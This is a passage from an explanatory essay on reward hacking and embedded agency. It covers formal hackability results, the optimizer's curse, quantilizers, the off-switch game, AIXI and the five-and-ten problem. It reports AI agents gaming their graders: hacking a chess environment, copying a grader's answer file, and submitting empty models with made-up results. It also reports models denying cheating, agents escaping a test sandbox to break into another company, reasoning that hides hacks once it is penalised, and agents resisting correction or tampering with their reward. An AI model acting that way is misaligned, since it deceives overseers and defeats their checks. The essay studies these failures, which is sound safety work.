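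Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if the agent has two policies, π and π′, with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π′ to π then improves the proxy score but makes the true result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, so raising the proxy score never makes the true result worse.

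In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is safe if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean. Any plan with a higher proxy score cleans more of the two rewarded rooms and loses at most the kitchen, so the owner is never worse off. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which are together worth 2 to the owner.

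Whether it is safe to ignore small differences also depends on the values involved. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5.

Even the safe proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose it pays for the attic and bedroom, and compare two policies:

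| Policy | Average proxy score per day | Average true value per day |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the kitchen every day | 0 | 1 |
| Clean the whole house one day in six, otherwise nothing | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The second policy has the higher proxy score but leaves the owner worse off. Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens with almost every proxy. If the agent can use any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

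The example of cleaning the whole house one day in six shows how a simple version of the proof works. In true value, cleaning the kitchen daily is equal to cleaning the whole house one day in three. By the proxy, it is equal to never cleaning at all. The two rewards therefore disagree about whether cleaning the kitchen daily is better than cleaning the whole house at any frequency between zero and one day in three. They avoid such a gap only if both match each policy to the same frequency of whole-house cleaning, in which case they rank all policies identically.

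It doesn't help to consider only policies that are close to the best by the proxy, or only those that are almost free of randomness. If the agent has a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist, as in the example of the robot before it could randomise. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that second theorem, which fails if the policies differ along only one dimension.

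*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition is too restrictive, since hardly any proxy can pass. Skalse and colleagues largely concede this. A single pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never produce either of them. For example, a robot rewarded for washing dishes could in principle get a low score by solving climate change instead, but this isn't a realistic concern. The theorem therefore doesn't predict how often agents will exploit a proxy, but it does mean that a designer can't establish a proxy's safety without considering which policies the agent might find.

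### Why a wider search makes errors worse

The more options an agent compares, the more it tends to overrate the one it rates highest. Suppose Pac-Man estimates the value of several plans, each worth 100 points. His estimates have independent random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds are within 10 points of the true value.

| Plans compared | Average estimate for the best-looking plan | Overrated by |
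|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 115 | 1.5 standard deviations |
| 100 | 125 | 2.5 standard deviations |
| 1,000 | 132 | 3.2 standard deviations |

Even when each estimate of a plan's value is unbiased, choosing the plan with the highest estimate favours plans whose value was overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

When all the plans are equally good, the optimizer's curse only means that the chosen plan turns out worse than its score predicted. It does damage when a few bad plans have scores that are far too high. Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits a bug that earns a huge score and achieves nothing. An agent that examines 10 random plans has a 1% chance of finding such a plan. The chance is about 10% with 100 plans, 63% with 1,000, and over 99.99% with 10,000. The same score can therefore work well for a weak agent that examines few plans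 and fail for a stronger one that examines many.

A partial remedy is to move each estimate towards the typical value, moving unreliable estimates further. Suppose plans are usually worth about 50 points, with a standard deviation of 20. A familiar plan has an estimate of 90 with a typical error of 5, and a strange one has an estimate of 100 with a typical error of 30. The corrected estimates are 88 and 65, so the agent should choose the familiar plan. But this works only if the agent knows which estimates are unreliable, and an exploit may look like a reliable way to score.

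### How often current agents exploit their scores

Language models that work as agents often get their scores from automatic tests, which they may be able to read or edit. Palisade Research told models to win a chess game against Stockfish, a program they had no realistic chance of beating. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of runs and never won normally. The older o1-preview tried to hack it in 36% of 123 runs. The task had no honest way to succeed, so these rates are probably much higher than in ordinary work.

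*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks they could complete honestly. In one task, the agent had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. In one run, o3 noticed a file containing the grader's answers and copied them in two steps. In another task, the agent had to train a model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, saw that it never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file with made-up results.

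The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training, had a rate of 0.6%. R1-Zero's later training was reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on examples of good answers. This suggests that training on a score teaches models to exploit scores, but the two training processes differed in other ways.

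The rates also depended on how much work it took to complete a task honestly. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, in which successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The shortcuts stayed the same, but exploit rates rose for all 13 models, to 22.3% for R1-Zero and 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An increase as small as Sonnet's could be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain increases in all 13 models. Testing an agent only on easy tasks may therefore miss cheating that appears on harder ones.

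Those models are now old, and newer ones vary even more. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using. The rates below come from Faisal, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

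| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Other tests give different figures for the same models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on a benchmark of tasks with planted temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. On one task, adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these quick experiments very tentative. If the result holds up, though, a low cheating rate on a test may partly reflect the model recognising that it is being tested.

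Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them denied it when asked. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

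### Rewriting the score

The most direct repair is to improve the scoring rule. Suppose human players of the boat game average 1,000 points and the circling agent gets 1,200. If the designer adds a 300-point bonus for finishing, an agent that races as well as a person gets 1,300, so racing now scores more than circling. But if the agent later finds a lagoon worth 1,400, it will go back to circling. A designer can close each loophole only after finding it, and a larger bonus may create new ones, such as ramming other boats to finish sooner.

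A designer can have the agent learn the score instead of writing it by hand. OpenAI suggested using demonstrations of good races by people, human ratings of the agent's behaviour, or experience from other racing games. A learned score can also be wrong. An agent that learned from games with a small penalty for leaving the road might apply the same penalty where leaving the road is deadly.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct an existing proxy score. It proves a guarantee against hacking, as Skalse and colleagues define it, but only for two policies: the best one under the repaired score and a reference policy. That may be enough to ensure that the trained policy improves on the reference, but it doesn't make the score safe for every policy the agent might try during training.

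Designers can also add a penalty for cheating, but they have to detect the cheating first. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes a test by Meta with 169 records of AI agents doing research. A record contains 264 commands on average, and typically only one is a cheat. Models had to identify the exact commands that were cheats. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed cheats and false alarms. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes detection easier by planting shortcuts that a program can recognise when an agent takes them. This is useful for measuring cheating, but it doesn't detect any other shortcuts an agent finds.

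Penalising visible signs of cheating can make the cheating harder to detect. In October 2026, Google reported that a penalty for taking shortcuts had mistakenly been applied to the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. To estimate the effect, researchers examined a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

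If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly discussed hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a similar run where the penalty couldn't affect the model's reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start. Google's penalty was itself a proxy that used talk of cheating to measure cheating, and the model learned to talk about it less.

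### Removing options and adding constraints

Designers can keep the score and remove ways to exploit it. In Thaman's log task, Thaman hid the folder containing the grader's answers, and the same agent then solved the task honestly. Across all the tasks, Thaman combined restricted file access with stricter checks, protected scoring code and randomised intermediate results. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

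An extra option can never lower the best score available to an ideal chooser. Thaman's result doesn't contradict this, because the agent's score differed from the designer's goal. Removing an option can lower the highest available score and still improve the result the designer cares about.

The measured downside was tiny, but the tasks were in a closed environment where Thaman could see which files mattered. A designer has to anticipate each exploit or block whole categories of action, and broad restrictions can also block honest work. For example, barring an agent from editing any test files stops it from cheating by changing the tests, but also keeps it from fixing a test that is wrong. Thaman expects stronger models to find subtler exploits, so designers would have to keep adding protection.

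A constraint limits how the agent may earn its score instead of removing particular moves. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues tried this with Pac-Man in *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019). They wanted the agent to play well without eating ghosts, even though each scared ghost was worth 200 points. They trained one policy on the game's score and a second on a reward that a program inferred from example games in which Pac-Man ate no ghosts.

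| Policy | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the game's score | About 1,680 | 1.5 |
| Learned from the example games | About 1,270 | 0.03 |

Sparing the ghosts lowered the score by about 400 points, of which the ghosts themselves account for about 300. To recover some of the loss, the researchers trained a third component to choose between the two policies at every move. It can follow the high-scoring policy when no scared ghost is nearby and switch to the other when one is. Observers can also see which policy is in control.

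One advantage of the method is that nobody has to write a rule about ghosts. But the designer still has to decide how many points a spared ghost is worth, and the second policy ate about one ghost every 33 games. That is good enough for Pac-Man, but it wouldn't be for a constraint such as "don't run over pedestrians". A programmer could enforce the ghost rule exactly by deleting every move onto a scared ghost's square, but only because those moves are easy to identify in the game.

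### Choosing less than the maximum

If extreme scores are most likely to be wrong, an agent could choose an option that is good enough instead of trying to get the highest score. The economist Herbert Simon called this "satisficing". A boat agent that satisfices might accept any plan worth at least 1,000 points, the average for human players in the example.

However, circling is worth 1,200, so it is also good enough. If the agent tries ordinary racing plans first, it will probably stop at one of them. But the rule doesn't rank racing above circling, so an agent that first considers circling in the lagoon will do that. Adding a maximum score below 1,200 would exclude this plan, but the agent could still circle until it reached 1,000 and then stop.

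Jessica Taylor proposed a more careful rule in *Quantilizers* (2016). The agent starts with a range of ordinary behaviour, such as the way people play the game. It ranks this behaviour by the proxy score and picks at random from the top tenth. Each option in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as it was in the ordinary behaviour, and the agent never picks the others.

This limits the expected damage that the score ignores, even if the designer has no idea what that damage is. Suppose people circle in the lagoon in one race out of 10,000, and each such race does 1,000 points' worth of hidden damage. The expected damage from ordinary play is 0.1 points per race. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth circles in one race out of 1,000, so its expected damage is 1 point per race. An agent that maximises the score circles every time and does 1,000 points of damage per race. More generally,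 the quantilizer makes no behaviour more than ten times as likely as it is in ordinary play, so the expected hidden damage rises at most tenfold, provided that the damage is never negative.

A quantilizer scores lower than an agent that always picks the highest-scoring plan. If scores follow a bell curve, plans picked from the top tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above ordinary play, while the best of 1,000 plans is about 3.2 above. A quantilizer also can't do much that people wouldn't occasionally do themselves, which rules out many of the new solutions that make AI useful.

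The tenfold limit isn't reassuring if the ordinary behaviour is already dangerous, since a 5% chance of disaster could become 50%. The limit also applies only to a single choice. An agent that separately picks from the top tenth at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. Picking once among whole plans keeps the limit at ten, but then the agent needs a realistic range of ordinary plans and can't freely change course halfway through.

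### Making the agent unsure of its score

The repairs so far assume that the agent takes its score literally. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that the agent should treat the score as evidence of what the designer wanted. Designers write a score with particular situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what they wanted in those situations but poor evidence of what they would want in others.

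Suppose a designer tests Pac-Man's score in mazes with ordinary floors, and Pac-Man then enters a maze with green tiles. The score has no term for green tiles, so it effectively values them at 0. Crossing one would save Pac-Man 10 moves. Before considering the score, he thinks green tiles are equally likely to be harmless or to be worth −100 points to the designer.

He asks how likely the designer was to write this score if green tiles are harmful, and how likely if they are harmless. The test mazes had no green tiles, so the score would have produced the same behaviour there in either case. It is therefore no evidence about the tiles, and the chance of harm remains 0.5. Crossing is worth 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −40, so he goes around.

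The answer changes if the designer did test the score in mazes with green tiles. A designer who disliked the tiles would have seen Pac-Man cross them and probably corrected the score. If such a designer is one-nineteenth as likely to leave the score unchanged as one who doesn't mind them, the chance of harm falls to 1/20. Crossing is then worth 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5, so Pac-Man crosses.

An agent that is unsure about its score may still take risks. If green tiles were also equally likely to be worth +100, the possible gains and losses would cancel out, and Pac-Man would cross an untested tile to save 10 moves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their agent avoid risk by planning for the worst of several plausible scores. In a simulated landscape, it usually kept away from lava that the designer had never considered, while an agent that took the score literally drove over it. But such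 caution also makes the agent avoid new things that are harmless or even good.

An unsure agent can also ask a person before it acts. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, examines when a robot would let a person switch it off. Suppose a household robot finds an old box and considers throwing it out. There is a 0.7 chance that the box is full of rubbish, in which case throwing it out is worth 40 to the owner. Otherwise it contains family photographs, and throwing it out is worth −60. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and give the owner, who knows what is in the box, time to press the off switch.

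| Option | Rubbish (0.7) | Photographs (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the box out immediately | 40 | −60 | 28 − 18 = 10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce the plan and wait | 40 | 0 | 28 |

Waiting is the best option because the owner stops the robot only when its plan is bad. The robot's own utility function therefore gives it a reason to keep its off switch working. Thornley's proposal to leave gaps in an agent's preferences is meant to achieve the same result without relying on the agent's doubts.

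Owners sometimes make mistakes, which weakens the argument. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 28(1 − e) − 18e = 28 − 46e. This is more than 10 as long as e is below about 39%. But if the robot is 99% sure that the box is full of rubbish, acting immediately is worth 39.6 − 0.6 = 39 and waiting is worth 39.6 − 40.2e, so the robot waits only if the owner is wrong less than 1.5% of the time. If asking also takes up a point's worth of the owner's time, the robot doesn't wait even for an owner who is never wrong.

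The robot is therefore willing to stop only while it is in doubt. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the robot has learned all it can about what its owner wants, it no longer expects to gain anything from correction. If its conclusions are right, this does little harm. But Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a mistake in the robot's assumptions can remove its reason to obey when it most needs correction. For example, if a programming error makes the robot give photographs a probability of zero, it will treat the owner's rush towards the off switch as a mistake and throw out the box.

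## When the agent is part of the world it acts on

The program that controls Pac-Man runs outside the maze. The game file gives it a list of legal moves and a function that returns the state after each one. Ghosts cannot damage the program, and nothing in the maze depends on how it reasons. The standard setup for a choice likewise assumes a boundary between the agent and the world, and a known function from options to outcomes.

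*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) examines what happens without these assumptions by comparing two imaginary agents. The first, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. He is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game.

Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning she is part of the world she acts on. Other things in that world can damage her, copy her or predict her. She is smaller than the world, so she can't store a complete model of it. Her decision is also a fact about the world, and she makes only one of the choices open to her, so it is unclear what it means for a different choice to have been worse.

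### AIXI, the ideal outside agent

The best mathematical model of Alexei is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence, though still far from current practice. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every program that could be producing its observations. It discards the programs that don't fit its history so far and chooses the policy π with the highest value of

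Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(q, π)

The sum runs over the remaining programs q, ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and R(q, π) is the total reward π would earn if q were running the world. Suppose two programs fit everything Pac-Man has seen but disagree about where the ghost will turn next. If one is 20 bits long and the other 30, AIXI treats the shorter one as 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely.

Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI defines intelligence only for an agent much larger than its world. They don't object that no computer can run it, since an idealisation can be useful without being practical. AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so it can't consider a world that contains AIXI. In any world, its predictions are at most ℓ bits worse in total, by a standard measure of error, than those of any predictor ℓ bits long. But the known guarantees for its actions assume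 that the true environment is among those it considers.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI, which maximises reward, to general utility functions over histories of actions and observations. They require only that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to a history's utility. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, an agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t, and 0 if it never takes it. Whatever step the agent chooses, it would get more by waiting one step longer.

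The extension must also handle histories that end. Some programs produce observations for a while and then stop, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. Suppose one of AIXI's programs predicts Pac-Man's next 100 screens and then nothing. The usual interpretation is that Pac-Man dies at that point, so the utility function must give a value to the finished history. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the program may just have no prediction for what comes next, in which case anything could follow. They examine an agent that assumes the worst continuation.

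These two interpretations can lead to different choices. In another of their examples, action 1 earns 1 point and action 2 earns 2 points, but each time the agent takes action 2, there is a 50% chance that the history ends before it receives the points. Points received at step t are multiplied by 1/2ᵗ.

| Policy | The agent dies | Anything could follow, and the agent assumes the worst |
|---|---|---|
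| Always take action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always take action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

If the history ends in death, the agent that always takes action 2 receives its points at step t with probability 1/2ᵗ, so its total is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. If anything could follow, the agent still earns 1 point per step in the worst continuation, because this environment has no lower reward. That guarantees a total of 1, and the extra point for each step before the history ends adds 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3, for a total of 4/3. The agent should therefore avoid action 2 under the first interpretation and take it under the second. If 0 were also a possible reward, the agent would earn nothing in the worst continuation, and the two interpretations would agree.

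Neither interpretation is fully satisfactory. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that programs tend to stop producing output when there is a real chance of death. If death stops all further rewards, an agent that can only lose points will also prefer death. Wyeth and Hutter concede, too, that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that is part of its world can run into trouble even when that world is simple enough to understand completely. Suppose an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. Let A be the agent's choice and U the amount it receives. The agent knows its own source code and the world's. The world's code sets U = 5 if A = 5 and U = 10 if A = 10.

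The usual formula asks for the expected utility of each option, given that the agent takes it. If the agent can work out that it will take the $10, the probability that it takes the $5 is zero, and the formula divides zero by zero. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider an agent that uses proofs instead. It spends some time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form

"If A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y"

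where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This looks safe, because the $10 obviously pays more. But if the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5.

The reason is that in logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. If the agent takes the $5, then "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true, and so is "if A = 10 then U = 1,000,000". Let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The argument then runs as follows:

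1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent's search would reach.
2. The agent finds a proof that favours the $5, so it takes the $5.
3. The world pays 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, which makes the second half true as well.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.

The agent can prove line 5 itself, because the argument relies only on the two source codes. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if a system of this kind can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

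Every sentence the agent has proved is true, but it mistakenly reads "if A = 10 then U = 0" as a prediction of what *would* happen if it took the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking won't correct the mistake, and neither will experience, because the agent never takes the $10.

If the agent looks for proofs about each note separately and tries short proofs first, it quickly finds the correct payoffs and avoids the problem here. But in a more complicated world with the same payoffs, a spurious proof may be shorter than the correct one. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes another risk: if an agent checks proofs it receives from outside, a malicious supplier can mislead it with a valid but spurious one.

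Löb's theorem can also lead to good results. Levine describes FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof about the other. They can prove that if their cooperation is provable, they will cooperate, and by Löb's theorem this makes their cooperation provable. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves a similar result for programs that limit the length of the proofs they search. Two copies of such a program cooperate if the limit is high enough.

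### Uncertainty and random choice

No real agent is certain what it will do, since its hardware could fail. This uncertainty removes the division by zero in the five-and-ten problem, but the resulting estimates may be useless. Suppose Pac-Man is back at the junction where going left was worth −41 and going right was worth −1. He is almost sure he will go left, and he thinks he would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged his circuits. A damaged Pac-Man would soon run into a ghost, so his expected utility *given* that he goes right is about −500. He therefore goes left, which confirms his belief.

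*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) attributes the error to the conditional probability, which includes information about what might cause the agent to take the action. The agent needs to know only what the action would bring about.

The agent could instead occasionally act at random and learn from what happens. If it faces the two notes 1,000 times and picks at random 2% of the time, it will randomly take the $10 about ten times, which is enough to learn what that choice pays. The agent must be unable to predict when it will pick at random. Otherwise it could treat the random choices as a special case and ignore what they show about its ordinary ones.

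Random choice still misleads the agent when an action's result depends on whether others expect it. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might be profitable, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or might excuse it as a glitch. An agent that learned from this to steal regularly wouldn't get the job. Random choice is also a poor way to learn about actions that could destroy the agent, because Emmy, unlike Pac-Man, can't start a new game.

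### Doing what the agent proves it will not do

Vladimir Nesov suggested another repair, known as playing chicken with the universe. Before comparing its options, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take a particular option. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes that option. A reliable proof system can never prove that the agent won't take the $10, because the agent would then take it, making the conclusion false. This blocks the spurious proof, which depended on showing that the agent wouldn't take the $10.

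*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that something like this rule is unavoidable in one simple model. The agent can tell whether any sentence has a proof, which no real computer can do. For each option, it goes through a list of possible utilities and keeps the first one it can prove would follow from choosing that option. It takes the $5 note if it tries 5 first for that note and 0 first for the $10 note, but it takes the $10 note if it tries 10 first for both.

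The order in which the agent tries utilities matters because a proof that it won't take an option makes every claim about that option's utility provable. The agent then assigns the option whichever utility it tried first. If it tries the highest possible utility first, it assigns that utility to every option it provably won't take, which has much the same effect as Nesov's rule. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other order guarantees the best result for all payoffs.

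The rule works by preventing the agent from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen finds this unappealing and leaves open whether an agent that could edit its own code would delete the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. An agent that takes any option to which it assigns probability zero may still assign an option only an infinitely small probability, which doesn't help it estimate what the option would lead to.

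*Troll Bridge* describes another case where an agent makes a bad decision because of Löb's theorem. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, but a troll will blow up the bridge, for −10, if the agent crosses because its proof system contains a contradiction. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to −10. It would then cross only if it had also proved that crossing leads to something better. Its proof system would then contain a contradiction, so the troll would blow up the bridge. Hence if the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing leads to −10, so it stays put, although with a consistent proof system it could have crossed safely. Playing chicken doesn't help if the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses because of that rule. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*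 later suggests ways to approach the problem but doesn't work out a solution.

### Probabilities for unproved statements

These agents treat a statement as either proved or not, while people can be fairly confident of a mathematical claim without a proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all statements in a formal language and improves them over time. The statements can be about the results of long computations or the algorithm's own probabilities. Levine compares the probabilities to prices in a market where each statement is a stock. The prices must not allow any trader using a reasonably fast strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

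Logical induction lets an embedded agent be uncertain about its own choice, but it doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) considers an agent that uses a logical inductor's probabilities to estimate the utility of each note, given that it takes that note. The agent is not guaranteed to learn to take the $10. A bet on what happens if it takes the $10 is refunded whenever it takes the $5. If the market starts out too pessimistic about the $10, the agent takes the $5 every time, so no trader can profit by correcting the price. Choosing at random would settle some of these bets, but it would bring back the problem of the security guard.

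### When others can predict the agent

The security guard's difficulty arose because the interviewer could predict the agent. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple card game with the same feature. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob is good at predicting how Alice reasons, though he can't see her face.

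If Alice draws a low card, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high. He then states a probability of 1 and she loses $1, so her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob always states a probability of 0.5 and she loses 25 cents. So before the draw, Alice should want to commit to hiding the card, even though she would rather show it after drawing a low one.

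Under updateless decision theory, Alice does whatever would have seemed best before she saw the card. This lets her keep the secret without any outside commitment. The theory works well if her earlier self could foresee every situation, but Emmy is too small to do that and will keep thinking of new possibilities.

### Drawing the boundary in different places

Anyone outside the five-and-ten problem can solve it easily by writing down a table with one row for each note. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) studies such tables. In a Cartesian frame, the rows are the agent's possible choices, the columns are the environment's, and each cell is the world that results. The same worlds can be divided into agent and environment in several ways. For example, the agent can be a whole company, or just its sales department, with the rest of the company as part of the environment.

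Garrabrant's main example is another person deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the umbrella** | Umbrella in the rain | Umbrella in the sun |
| **Leave it at home** | No umbrella in the rain | No umbrella in the sun |

The agent can *ensure* a result if some row contains only worlds with that result. The person can therefore ensure having an umbrella, or not having one. They can also ensure staying dry, since they are dry in both worlds in the top row. But they can't ensure getting wet, and they can't ensure having an umbrella only when it rains. The four worlds have 16 subsets, and for seven of these, the person can ensure that the actual world is in the subset.

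If the person sees the weather first, the table gains two rows, "take the umbrella only if it rains" and "take it only if it's sunny", and the number of sets they can ensure rises to nine. The table can also include worlds where the agent never exists. For example, a third column could represent a meteor striking before the person is born. Every cell in that column is the same world, so the person can no longer ensure having an umbrella. The best they can ensure is "umbrella or meteor".

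In a longer paper with the same title, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) also use frames to model commitment. They treat an agent that has given up some rows as a part of its earlier self. Alice gains from committing only because Bob responds differently once he knows which rows she can still choose.

Cartesian frames make it easier to compare boundaries, but they assume that the agent can choose freely. They don't explain how a program that knows its own code should work out the outcomes of options it won't choose. Demski and Garrabrant point out that anyone who describes a decision problem and then asks how different agents would do has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, which they consider most of the work.

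### Changing its own goals or sensors

An embedded agent's utility function and sensors are part of the world, so its options may include changing them. Suppose Pac-Man could reach the computer that runs his game. He expects 300 more points if he keeps playing. He could instead use his last 50 moves to make the score counter show 999,990, or to rewrite his utility function so that every outcome is worth a million.

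| Option | Present utility, from events in the maze | Number on the counter | Utility function he would have afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play on | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Change the counter | −50 | 999,990 | −50 |
| Rewrite the utility function | −50 | −50 | 1,000,000 |

An agent that maximises expected utility uses the first column, because its present utility function is the one it has when it chooses, so it plays on. In a formal analysis of this case in 2016, Tom Everitt and colleagues found that an agent which scores the future by its *later* utility function will want to rewrite that function, while one that uses its present function and foresees the effects of a rewrite has no reason to. An agent that doesn't foresee those effects may damage its goals by accident. As with the pill that would make Pac-Man want to stand still, rationality may not require an agent to judge the future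 by its present utilities, but a designer can build one that does.

Such an agent may still have good reasons to change its goals. The company facing ransom demands, for example, would do better by its present utility function if it visibly rewrote its goals so that it would never pay.

Using present utilities also doesn't prevent an agent from tampering with its reward. If Pac-Man's present utility is the number on the counter, the second column is the right one and he should change the counter. AIXI has this problem because it values the reward signal it receives. Wyeth and Hutter say AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. They cite a 2022 paper in which Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that an advanced agent would try to control how it receives its reward. Such an agent would also have a reason to stop people from undoing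 the change.

A utility function over observations can fail in the same way. A cleaning robot that values camera images of clean floors could tape a photograph over its lens. In Wyeth and Hutter's extension, a history includes the robot's actions as well as its observations, so the designer could give a low utility to any history in which the robot covers the lens. But the designer would have to recognise every sequence of actions that leads to the lens being covered.

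The robot has no reason to cover its lens if it values clean floors themselves and predicts that the floor under the photograph will stay dirty. This requires a model of the world that includes both the floors and the lens. The robot may revise that model as it learns, which can cause a problem that Demski and Garrabrant call an ontological crisis. If Pac-Man wants pellets and then discovers that his world consists of numbers in a computer's memory, he has to decide which patterns of numbers count as pellets. His utility function doesn't specify which patterns count, because its designer wrote it for a world of pellets.

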